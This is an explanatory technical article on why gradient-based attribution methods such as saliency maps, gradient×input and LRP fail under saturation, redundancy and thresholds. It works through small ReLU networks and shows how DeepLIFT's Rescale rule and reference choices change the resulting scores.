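# Saturation and other failures of gradient-based attribution in deep networks

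## What gradient attribution measures

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. They give each part of an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, an attribution score that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. The scores are computed from the gradient, the same kind of quantity used to train the network, and they take little compute because one backward pass scores every part of the input at once. Engineers use these scores to check whether an image classifier responds to an object or to its background, and biologists use them to find the short DNA patterns behind a prediction about gene regulation.

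The best-known weakness of these methods is saturation. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input. Where the output has levelled off, it hardly responds, so the score can be near zero for a feature that the output depends on heavily.

### From inputs to a score

Attribution methods treat a trained network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number. For a photograph, the inputs are pixel intensities and the output might be a score for "dog". Layers of units connect the inputs to the output. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

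The most common of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z and is flat for every negative z. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0, about 0.0066 at z = 5 and about 0.000045 at z = 10.

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid or, for several classes, a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The scores that enter this last step are called logits and can be any real number. For a classifier with several classes, the recent survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the logit as the output that attribution should explain.

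### Slopes as scores

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is how fast the output f changes as xᵢ moves slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all d inputs. Backpropagation computes it by working from the output back to the inputs and multiplying the signal at each unit by that unit's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive, which leaves the signal unchanged, and slope 0 when its input is negative, which makes the signal zero. Because the slopes multiply, a single unit with slope 0 on the only path between an input and the output makes that input's score zero.

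Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed the gradient as an image called a saliency map. They started with a linear classifier, which scores an image I as w·I + b, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They therefore mapped the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the three channels for colour images.

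The maps do carry information. Simonyan et al. used them to seed a segmentation procedure and entered it in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where it reached 46.4% error. The winner reached 29.9%, but it was trained for localisation, while their network was trained only on image labels. By their own account, though, a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change very little to move the score a lot. That measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the current score.

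Gradient×input comes closer than the gradient alone to measuring an input's contribution. People who debug linear models multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to find what the feature adds to the total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of these coefficients in a deep network, which makes gradient×input a reasonable starting point. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) treats the product as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. An input with value 3 and slope 2 scores 6, meaning that the output should fall by 6 if the input is set to zero. This estimate is exact if the slope stays at 2 from 3 to 0, but it can be badly wrong if the slope changes.

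*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which runs the ordinary backward pass but also sets any negative signal that reaches a ReLU to zero.

Another approach, occlusion, is a form of single-input perturbation that removes part of the input instead of taking derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible. The results are easy to interpret, but every position of the square requires another run of the network, while a gradient requires one backward pass for the whole image.

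### A light that is already on

Suppose a light is wired so that either of two switches can turn it on. If the first switch is already on, flipping the second changes nothing, and someone who tested only the second would conclude that it wasn't connected to the light. If both are on, turning off either one leaves the light on, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the light is on only because of them.

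Two separate troubles can produce a result like this, and it pays to keep them apart.

Saturation can occur even in a function of one input. Sundararajan et al. give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the saliency score and gradient×input are both zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the entire output. Occlusion would detect this effect, since setting x to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Saturation alone therefore hides an input's effect from methods that test small changes, but not from those that test large ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list saturation as the reason that a feature can alter a prediction substantially and yet receive a gradient near zero.

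Two features are redundant when either is enough to produce the output, like two switches that can each turn on a light. Changing one feature alone, even removing it entirely, doesn't affect the output because the other is still there. Occluding one feature at a time therefore misses the dependence, as gradients do. Detecting it requires removing both features, or removing one and then measuring the effect of the other.

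The literature often uses "saturation" to refer to both flat outputs and redundant features. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a two-input network that has both problems, since the gradient is zero and removing either input alone has no effect. A method that replaces small changes with large ones deals with the flat output but may not deal with the redundancy, so evidence that a method works on flat outputs is not by itself evidence that it works on redundant features.

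### Compared with what?

Measuring the effect of a large change to an input requires choosing what to change it to. Removing a pixel, for example, means replacing its value with another, such as black, grey or the average colour of its surroundings. The reference is the neutral input that supplies these values. Papers on integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between the reference and the input, call it the baseline. Sundararajan et al. justify using a reference by the way people assign blame. People judge whether something caused an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the reference represents its absence. For object recognition, they suggest a black image.

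Gradient×input has a reference too, though users seldom choose it. Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ uses zero as the reference, since xᵢ is the input's difference from zero. With another reference x′, the product becomes (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation have no reference. Shrikumar and colleagues criticized them for this in 2017, arguing that such methods describe the output's behaviour only at the exact input and ignore its behaviour over a range.

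The choice of reference can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against a reference of (0, 0), the two inputs play the same role, so a symmetric method gives each of them ½. Against (1, 0), the first input equals its reference value, so the second gets the full 1. Both attributions are valid for the same network and prediction.

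Once there is a reference, the scores have a total to match. Completeness is the property that they add up to the output minus the output at the reference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φᵢ is the score of input i. In DeepLIFT, a method that sends differences from the reference backwards through the network instead of derivatives, this property is called summation-to-delta. It provides a way to check for lost credit without knowing the correct scores. In the one-input example above, the output at x = 2 exceeds the output at the reference 0 by 1, but gradient×input gives a score of 0, so the whole difference is unaccounted for.

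Sarpong and Commey write that gradient×input satisfies completeness only when f is linear, which is slightly too strict. A ReLU network without biases also satisfies it, with zero as the reference, because multiplying the network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Most networks in use have biases, which can change the slope of the output along the line from zero to the input.

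Completeness is also a limited guarantee, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. If a single input differs from its reference, this determines that input's score. But if ten thousand pixels differ, a method could assign the entire total to one pixel in the corner and still satisfy completeness.

The need for scores to add up also explains the preference for logits. In a 2016 example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and both reference inputs are 0, so the reference output is 0.5. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is practically 1, and x₁ receives the whole difference of 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, the output is still practically 1, so the same difference is split between the two inputs and each receives 0.25. The score of x₁ halves even though x₁ adds as much to the sum as before. Measured at the logit, its contribution is 100 in both cases.

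Gradients benefit even more from scoring the logit instead of the sigmoid's output. The slope of that sigmoid at 100 is effectively zero, while the slope of the logit with respect to x₁ is 1. Scoring the logit removes the saturation of the final step with no drawback, but it doesn't fix flat units deeper in the network, which are the harder problem.

### DNA as an input

Much of the evidence about saturation comes from networks that take DNA sequences as input, partly because DeepLIFT's inventors worked in genomics. A DNA sequence is a string of four bases, written A, C, G and T. Networks need numerical input, so one-hot coding turns a sequence of length L into a table with L rows and four columns, one column per base. Each row has a 1 in the column for the base at that position and a 0 in the other three, so a G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0).

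With zero as the reference, gradient×input at each position is the gradient for the base that is present, because the entries for the other three bases are zero. That gradient describes the effect of a small change in the base's entry, such as raising a G from 1 to 1.01, which is impossible in real DNA. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, trace one source of noise in the scores to the network's behaviour on tables that correspond to no possible sequence.

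The features of interest are motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins bind when they regulate a gene. Because a protein tolerates some variation (GATA1, for example, binds both GATAA and GATTA), biologists describe a motif by the probability of each base at each position. To compute a sequence's log-odds score, which measures how well it matches the motif, they divide the probability of each observed base under the motif by its probability in background DNA, take the logarithm, and add up the results. If G makes up 20% of the background, a G adds ln(0.9/0.2), about 1.5, at a position where the motif has G with probability 0.9, and subtracts about 1.4 where that probability is 0.05. A high score means that the sequence resembles the motif much more than it resembles background DNA. For another protein, TAL1, CAGATG is a strong match and CAGTTG a weak one.

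The DNA version of occlusion is in silico (computer-based) mutagenesis. The researcher changes one base at a time, runs the model on the altered sequence and records how the prediction changes. A sequence of 200 bases has 600 such variants, three for each position. All of them are possible DNA sequences, so the method avoids fractional bases. Redundancy is still a problem, because if a sequence has two copies of a motif and one is enough, damaging either copy barely changes the prediction.

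Geneticists call the mutation of every position in a sequence "saturation mutagenesis", and its computational counterpart sometimes has the same name. In that phrase, "saturation" refers to how thoroughly the experiment covers the sequence and is unrelated to whether a model's output is flat.

Motifs suit the question because the correct attribution can be known, unlike in photographs. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that every empirical test of attribution they could think of failed to separate errors from the altered data, the model and the attribution method. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels, for instance, creates images unlike any in the training set, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Measuring how much of the score lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object penalises a method for giving some of the score to the background, even when the classifier used the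 background.

Simulated DNA avoids much of this. The researcher generates a random background sequence, inserts motifs at recorded positions, and sets the label by a rule about which motifs are present. The features that determine the label are then known to the exact base, so the researcher can count how often a method misses one.

The researcher, though, knows for certain only the rule behind the labels. The network learned from examples and may have picked up only part of that rule. Motifs also occur by chance in the random background, and Shrikumar and colleagues found in 2016 that these chance motifs accounted for most of their network's mistakes. A planted motif with a score of zero is therefore evidence against the attribution method only if there is good reason to think the network used the motif. That reason is strongest when the label depends on two motifs together and the network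 reliably predicts it, because it could hardly do so while ignoring one of them.

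## How gradients lose a feature in small networks

One ReLU is enough to build the light with two switches. Take two inputs, i₁ and i₂, each 1 when its switch is on and 0 when it is off, and let

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

This is the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017. When both inputs are 0, h is 1 and y is 0. As the inputs grow, y equals their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

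### Two inputs, one flat output

At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so h = 0 and y = 1. The slope of y with respect to h is −1, and the slope of h with respect to either input is 0, because the ReLU is inactive. Their product is 0, so both gradients are 0 and so is gradient×input. (The 2017 paper at one point puts the zero in the wrong place, at the slope of y with respect to h, which is −1 everywhere.)

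Deleting one input at a time doesn't reveal the inputs' effect either. Setting i₁ to 0 makes the ReLU's input 0, so h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. The same is true for i₂. Setting both to 0 raises h to 1 and lowers y to 0. Together, the two inputs account for the whole output, but both gradients and single deletions give each input an attribution of zero.

Other inputs to the same network pull saturation and redundancy apart:

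| i₁, i₂ | y | Gradient×input for i₁ | Drop in y if i₁ is 0 | Drop in y if both are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network is linear between (0.3, 0.3) and the reference (0, 0), so the attribution methods all agree there. At (2, 0) the network is saturated but the inputs are not redundant, so deleting i₁ shows its full effect. At (0.6, 0.6) the inputs are partly redundant. Deleting either one alone lowers the output by 0.4, and the two drops together leave 0.2 of the output unexplained. Of these points, (1, 1) is the only one where neither single deletion changes the output.

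Guided Backpropagation does worse than the plain gradient here. It discards negative signals at a ReLU, and the signal reaching h is always −1. Both inputs therefore get zero attribution everywhere, even at (0.3, 0.3), where the plain gradient is right.

The output of any ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its slope plus the sum of each bias times its slope. At (1, 1), the inputs and the bias inside the ReLU contribute 0, so the whole output comes from the 1 in y = 1 − h. In effect, gradient×input gives the missing credit to this constant, which is the same for every input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that leaving out the bias seems harmless in a linear model, but that the effect compounds in a network where every unit has a bias.

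### Almost flat

Some smooth functions level off without their gradients ever reaching zero, but the attribution scores can still be far too small. For example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 at x = 0 towards 1, and reaches 0.993 at x = 1. The slope there is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so gradient×input is also about 0.034 and accounts for only about 3% of the rise.

The score also moves in the wrong direction once x passes 0.2. It peaks there at 0.37, where the output is 0.63, and then shrinks as x and the output keep rising. By x = 2, the score is below 0.0005.

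This can change how the features rank. Suppose a second input z adds 0.05z to the output, and both inputs are 1. The first input adds 0.993 and the second adds 0.05, but their scores are 0.034 and 0.05, so the weaker input ranks first. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, describes the same near-flat effect for GELU and softplus, two activation functions shaped like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

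### Just past a threshold

Gradient×input can also give scores that are far too large. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 computes y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output, slope and score are all 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, the slope is 1 and the score is 10.01. Increasing the input by 0.02 therefore raises the score by 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the thresholding problem. The scores do sum to the output if the bias gets a score of −10, since 10.01 − 10 = 0.01, but a map of the inputs doesn't show the bias. Above the threshold, the input's score is always too high by exactly 10. That hardly matters at x = 1000, where the score is 1000 and the output is 990, but at x = 10.01 the score is about a thousand times the output.

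Saturation and thresholding both cause errors because the slope at an input can differ from the average slope between the reference and that input. For a single input, gradient×input is exact when the two slopes are equal. On a plateau, the slope at the input is lower than the average. Just past a threshold, it is much higher. For example, the slope at x = 10.01 is 1, while the average from x = 0 is about 0.001. A fix for vanishing scores alone would not correct the inflated ones.

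### What an inactive unit can tell

A ReLU outputs zero below its threshold, but turning it off can still change the network's output. Shrikumar and colleagues gave an example in 2016. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed a ReLU, and their reference values are 0. At the reference, the ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the ReLU is inactive and the network outputs 0.1. The gradients for both inputs are 0 there, yet the inputs have lowered the output by 0.4 by turning the ReLU off. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit with its value at the reference, attributes a third of the change (−0.13) to x₁ and two thirds (−0.27) to x₂.

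One formula that fits these numbers is 0.1 + 0.2 · ReLU(2 + x₁ + 2x₂). Resetting x₁ alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the ReLU's input is then exactly 0. Resetting x₂ alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, so single deletions would account for only half of the 0.4.

The first network works the same way, since y is 1 only because h is 0. The 2016 paper makes a similar point about recurrent networks, which use sigmoid and tanh units as gates on their memory. A gate can matter a great deal when it is fully open or fully shut, but its slope is close to zero in both positions.

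A zero gradient at an inactive unit misses a contribution only if the unit's output differs from its output at the reference. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the unit is off and the gradient is zero. The paper counts this as a failure because the inputs do affect the output in a nearby region, and larger inputs would indeed turn the unit on. But if the reference is also (0, 0), the output equals its reference value, so the correct contribution is zero.

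### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks like a way around all this because it never computes a derivative. It takes the output's value as a stock of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units below it in proportion to what each of them sent:

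R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here a_i is the output of the lower unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to j, and z_j is the total input to j, including its bias.

In a ReLU network this rule turns out to be gradient×input. Assume that in the upper layer each unit's relevance is its output times its gradient, R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j. That is true at the top, where the relevance is f itself and the slope of f with respect to f is 1. Putting it into the rule gives

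R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · ∂f/∂a_j

For a ReLU, a_j / z_j is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive, which equals its slope. The sum is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂a_i, so R_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i. The same step applies to each lower layer, down to the inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of this argument in 2016. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extended it to other activation functions by showing that LRP always replaces a unit's slope with its output divided by its input.

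The equivalence fails where that ratio differs from the slope. For a tanh unit that receives 5, the ratio is about 0.2 and the slope about 0.0002, so LRP keeps a signal that the gradient loses. For a sigmoid unit, the ratio becomes too large near zero. At an input of 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25, and Ancona's team found that the rule gave no meaningful attributions in sigmoid networks. The 2016 paper claims the equivalence for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A unit that rises to 1 and then stays there is piecewise linear, but when it receives 4 its ratio is ¼ and its slope is 0.

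*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) gives stricter conditions for the LRP rule to reduce to gradient×input. The nonlinearities must all be ReLUs or max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. The rule must also leave out the stabiliser, a small number that LRP usually adds to z_j to avoid dividing by a value near zero. Other LRP rules don't reduce to gradient×input at all.

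Under those conditions, LRP fails on flat outputs just as gradients do. Sundararajan and colleagues grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as methods whose large steps avoid flat regions, but the original LRP rule fails on their own one-input example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The ReLU outputs 0 there, so all the relevance goes to the output bias and x scores zero.

### Is a zero score a mistake?

The dispute is over whether a zero gradient counts as a failure, not over this arithmetic. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, a small change to either input does not change the output, and the zero gradient correctly reflects this.

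Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes what a feature contributed relative to a reference. In their example, two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ over ten years, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. Local attribution ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there returns $10, compared with $1.05 in the first. Global attribution ranks the first higher because it supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000. The rankings differ even though the model is linear and nothing has saturated.

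*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* says that Shrikumar's team judged local methods by a property of global ones, and that other researchers have done the reverse. It also shows that no saliency map can generally satisfy both completeness and "weak dependence". Weak dependence roughly means that the scores stay the same wherever the network is following the same linear formula. For example, if a network has one input and its output is rising along a straight line, completeness requires the score to rise with the output, but weak dependence requires the score to stay constant.

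Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make the strongest case for the gradient. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, where linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on a rule from game theory for sharing credit. A user who sees only these scores can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output near the current input. This result holds for sufficiently rich classes of models, including ordinary neural networks.

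A feature's contribution and its gradient cannot substitute for each other, as a function of one input shows. Let f(x) = x(2 − x), with an input of x = 2 and a reference of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so an attribution that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 0. But the slope at x = 2 is −2, so a small increase in x would lower the output. Saturation is the opposite case, where the contribution is 1 and the slope is 0.

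Bilodeau's team cite a practical example of this mistake. A study of clinical trials took near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP is based on) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A near-zero score doesn't justify that conclusion. Their theorem is about the worst model in the class, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but they also report failures on average across eight standard datasets.

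Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe the same disagreement in terms of neighbourhoods. Each method finds the linear function that best matches the network over a neighbourhood, which is a set of altered inputs. The gradient uses random changes to the input that shrink towards zero. Gradient×input scales the input down by an amount that shrinks towards zero, integrated gradients scales it by factors from 0 to 1, and occlusion deletes one feature at a time. The paper proves that no explanation can be accurate over every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

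The plain gradient is therefore accurate as a measure of sensitivity. Gradient×input is harder to defend, because its proponents offered it as an estimate of how the output changes when an input is set to zero, and that estimate can be wrong. In the one-input example at x = 2, it predicts no change, but the output falls by 1. Just past the threshold, it predicts a fall of 10.01, but the output falls by 0.01. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, it predicts no change from setting either input to zero, which happens to be correct.

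The best-known axiom in this area, Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(a), rules out the failure due to saturation alone but does not cover redundancy. If an input and its reference differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ too, the axiom requires a nonzero score for that feature. The gradient violates this in the one-input example. The axiom does not apply to (1, 1) against (0, 0), where two features differ. Against (0, 1), only i₁ differs, but the output is 1 in both cases, so the axiom allows a zero score. The gradient does violate Completeness for (1, 1) against (0, 0), since its scores add up to 0 but the output has risen by 1.

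### Two soldiers and one prisoner

The reply to the gradient's defenders is that a true answer to a narrow question can still mislead. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, borrow an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stop the first soldier and the prisoner still dies. Stop the second and he still dies. Each test gives a true result, and together they suggest that both soldiers are innocent. Only stopping both shows what they did. (Edin's team needed the example because attention in language models can behave the same way.)

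Lawyers call the failing test the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair it but don't agree on a replacement. *Causes and Explanations*, a two-part work on how to define an actual cause, describes two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match is enough to burn it down. Its definition allows us to suppose that the second match was never lit. The forest then burns only if the first match is lit, so the second part of the work counts each match as a cause.

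*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a definition of cause that lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Suppose two lit matches are each enough to set a forest on fire. If we remove one, the other stays lit and the forest still burns, so neither match alone is a cause, but the two together are. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a fire with two sufficient causes.

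The two definitions disagree about whether each match deserves individual credit, but under both, the fire had a cause. Someone who reads the two zero gradients as credit for the output can get the impression that nothing caused it. If the user wanted to know about small changes, the zeros are correct and the firing squad example is irrelevant.

How much this matters depends on how often networks contain redundant parts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundant causes are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, where many units in a layer act at once and some are likely to have similar effects. Its evidence is that engineers can prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. This suggests that networks have many redundant parts, but it doesn't show whether two particular features were redundant in a particular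 prediction.

### One deletion or several

A second network, y = ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1), also outputs 1 at (1, 1), but it needs both inputs. Deleting either one, or both, reduces y to 0. Any complete method that treats the two inputs alike must give each a score of ½ in both networks, even though the first network needs only one input. Comparing single with joint deletions distinguishes the two networks. Deleting one input leaves the output unchanged in the first network and lowers it by 1 in the second, while deleting both lowers it by 1 in each.

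In the two-switch network, one score per input cannot describe the effects of deleting the inputs both separately and together. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the effect of deleting those n together. Here, n = 1 requires both scores to be 0 and n = 2 requires them to add up to 1, so no pair of scores can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient×input, LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and one-at-a-time occlusion satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

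They also saw the difference in a network of sigmoid units that classified handwritten digits. When they removed pixels from an image of a zero in order of importance, the output changed faster at first with the ranking from one-at-a-time occlusion, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that many pixels in the middle of the image matter together, though none matters much alone. The example is a single image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

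Testing joint deletions directly takes a lot of computation because there are so many combinations of features to choose from. A DNA sequence of 200 bases has 19,900 pairs of positions and about 1.3 million triples. Testing pairs may not be enough either. If the sequence contains three copies of a motif and one copy is enough to produce the output, the third copy still produces it after any two are damaged.

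## How DeepLIFT assigns scores

Gradient×input goes wrong when the slope at the input differs from the average slope between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) instead computes an average slope for each nonlinear unit and combines these slopes by the same backward multiplication that produces a gradient.

The version of DeepLIFT that Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017 has one rule for linear layers and uses either Rescale or RevealCancel for nonlinear units. Their 2016 version had no equivalent of RevealCancel.

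### Differences and multipliers

The user first chooses a reference input. The network then runs on both the reference and the actual input, and the software records every unit's activation (its output) in each run. If a unit's activation is x on the actual input and x⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is

Δx = x − x⁰

The user sets reference values only for the inputs. The network's own computation supplies them for all the other units.

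Now let t be the output to explain, and let x₁, …, xₙ be units that together determine t, such as all the units in one layer. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t) such that

C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

This is summation-to-delta, or completeness, and it holds at every layer as well as at the inputs. Dividing a contribution by the difference behind it gives the multiplier:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

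A multiplier is like a derivative, but it describes the whole change from the reference instead of a tiny change at the input. It can therefore be nonzero where the derivative is zero.

Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If the units xᵢ feed a layer of units yⱼ, which in turn determine t, then

m(xᵢ, t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

Under this rule, the contributions of the xᵢ to t add up to Δt. Multiplying both sides by Δxᵢ and summing over i gives the total of these contributions on the left. On the right, the terms m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ are the contributions to yⱼ, which add up to Δyⱼ, so the right side becomes Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ. This is the sum of the contributions of the yⱼ to t, which equals Δt. If the scores add up at each step, they therefore add up across the whole network.

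The remaining task is to find the multiplier between each unit and its immediate inputs. Software can then work backwards from the output to compute each input's final multiplier, and multiply that by Δx to get the input's score.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sums in a network, including convolutions. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and DeepLIFT gives it no credit. This leaves Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight wᵢ, which is also the gradient of y with respect to xᵢ.

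The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh. Let y = f(z), where z is the weighted sum that enters the unit. Since z is the only input, it must account for all of Δy, and so

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz

On a graph of f, this is the slope of the straight line that joins the reference point to the actual one.

LRP uses a similar ratio, but it divides the output by the input, which gives about 50 for a sigmoid that receives 0.01. With a reference of 0, Rescale divides the change in output, 0.0025, by the change in input, 0.01, and gets 0.25, the true slope. Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2016 that the two methods give similar results if every reference activation is zero, as in a network with no biases and an all-zero reference.

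The ratio Δy/Δz is undefined when Δz is zero and numerically unstable when Δz is close to zero. As z approaches its reference value, the ratio approaches the derivative of f, so the 2017 paper uses the derivative instead. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, does this when |Δz| is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. The multiplier matters even when Δz is exactly zero, because the inputs' effects on z may cancel. If two inputs change z by +3 and −3, a derivative of 1 gives them contributions of +3 and −3 to the unit's output, while a multiplier of 0 would make both contributions zero.

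### Rescale on flat outputs and thresholds

The two-switch network computes z = 1 − i₁ − i₂, then h = ReLU(z), then y = 1 − h. With both inputs at 1 and a reference of (0, 0), the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | Reference | Actual input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to z is the weight, −1. The multiplier from z to h is −1/−2, or 0.5, whereas the gradient there is 0. The multiplier from h to y is −1. The product is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and each input has changed by 1, so each input's score is 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

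DeepLIFT also assigns sensible scores at the other points for this network. It gives each input a score of 0.3 at (0.3, 0.3) and 0.5 at (0.6, 0.6). At (2, 0), it gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2016 example of a ReLU that lowers the output by switching off. The output is 0.1 + 0.2 · ReLU(2 + x₁ + 2x₂), with both inputs at −1 and a reference of zero. The ReLU's input falls by 3, from 2 to −1, but its output falls by only 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The score for x₁ is therefore 0.2 × ⅔ × 1 × (−1), or about −0.13, and the score for x₂, whose weight is 2, is about −0.27.

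The Rescale rule corrects scores that are too large as well as those that are too small. For y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of 0, an input of 10.01 gives Δy = 0.01 and a multiplier of 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001. Multiplying by Δx = 10.01 gives a score of 0.01, equal to the output, whereas gradient×input gives 10.01. At x = 9.99 the score is 0, so it doesn't jump as x crosses the threshold, as gradient×input does.

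At (3, 1), either input of the two-switch network is still enough to turn the output on by itself. Rescale gives the ReLU a multiplier of −1/−4, or 0.25, so i₁ scores 0.75 and i₂ scores 0.25. The scores add up to the right total, but they are proportional to the sizes of the inputs, even though the extra size of i₁ made no difference to the output.

### The smaller of two numbers

A harder case for Rescale is a network that returns the smaller of two positive inputs. One ReLU is enough to build it:

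o = min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

Let i₁ = 2 and i₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0). The ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so o = 1. Both inputs are necessary for this output, since setting either to 0 reduces o to 0.

The gradient with respect to i₁ is 0. A small increase in i₁ raises both the first term of the formula and the ReLU, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. A small increase in i₂ lowers the ReLU and raises o at the same rate, so the gradient with respect to i₂ is 1. Gradient×input gives (0, 1).

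Integrated gradients give the same answer. Every point on the straight line from the reference to the input has the form (2s, s), with s running from 0 to 1. Since i₁ is larger than i₂ all along this line, the slopes stay at 0 and 1, so their averages are also 0 and 1.

The Rescale rule also fails. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1, the same as its slope. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes 2 and i₂ contributes −1. The formula subtracts these contributions, so i₁ ends with 2 − 2 = 0 and i₂ with 0 − (−1) = 1.

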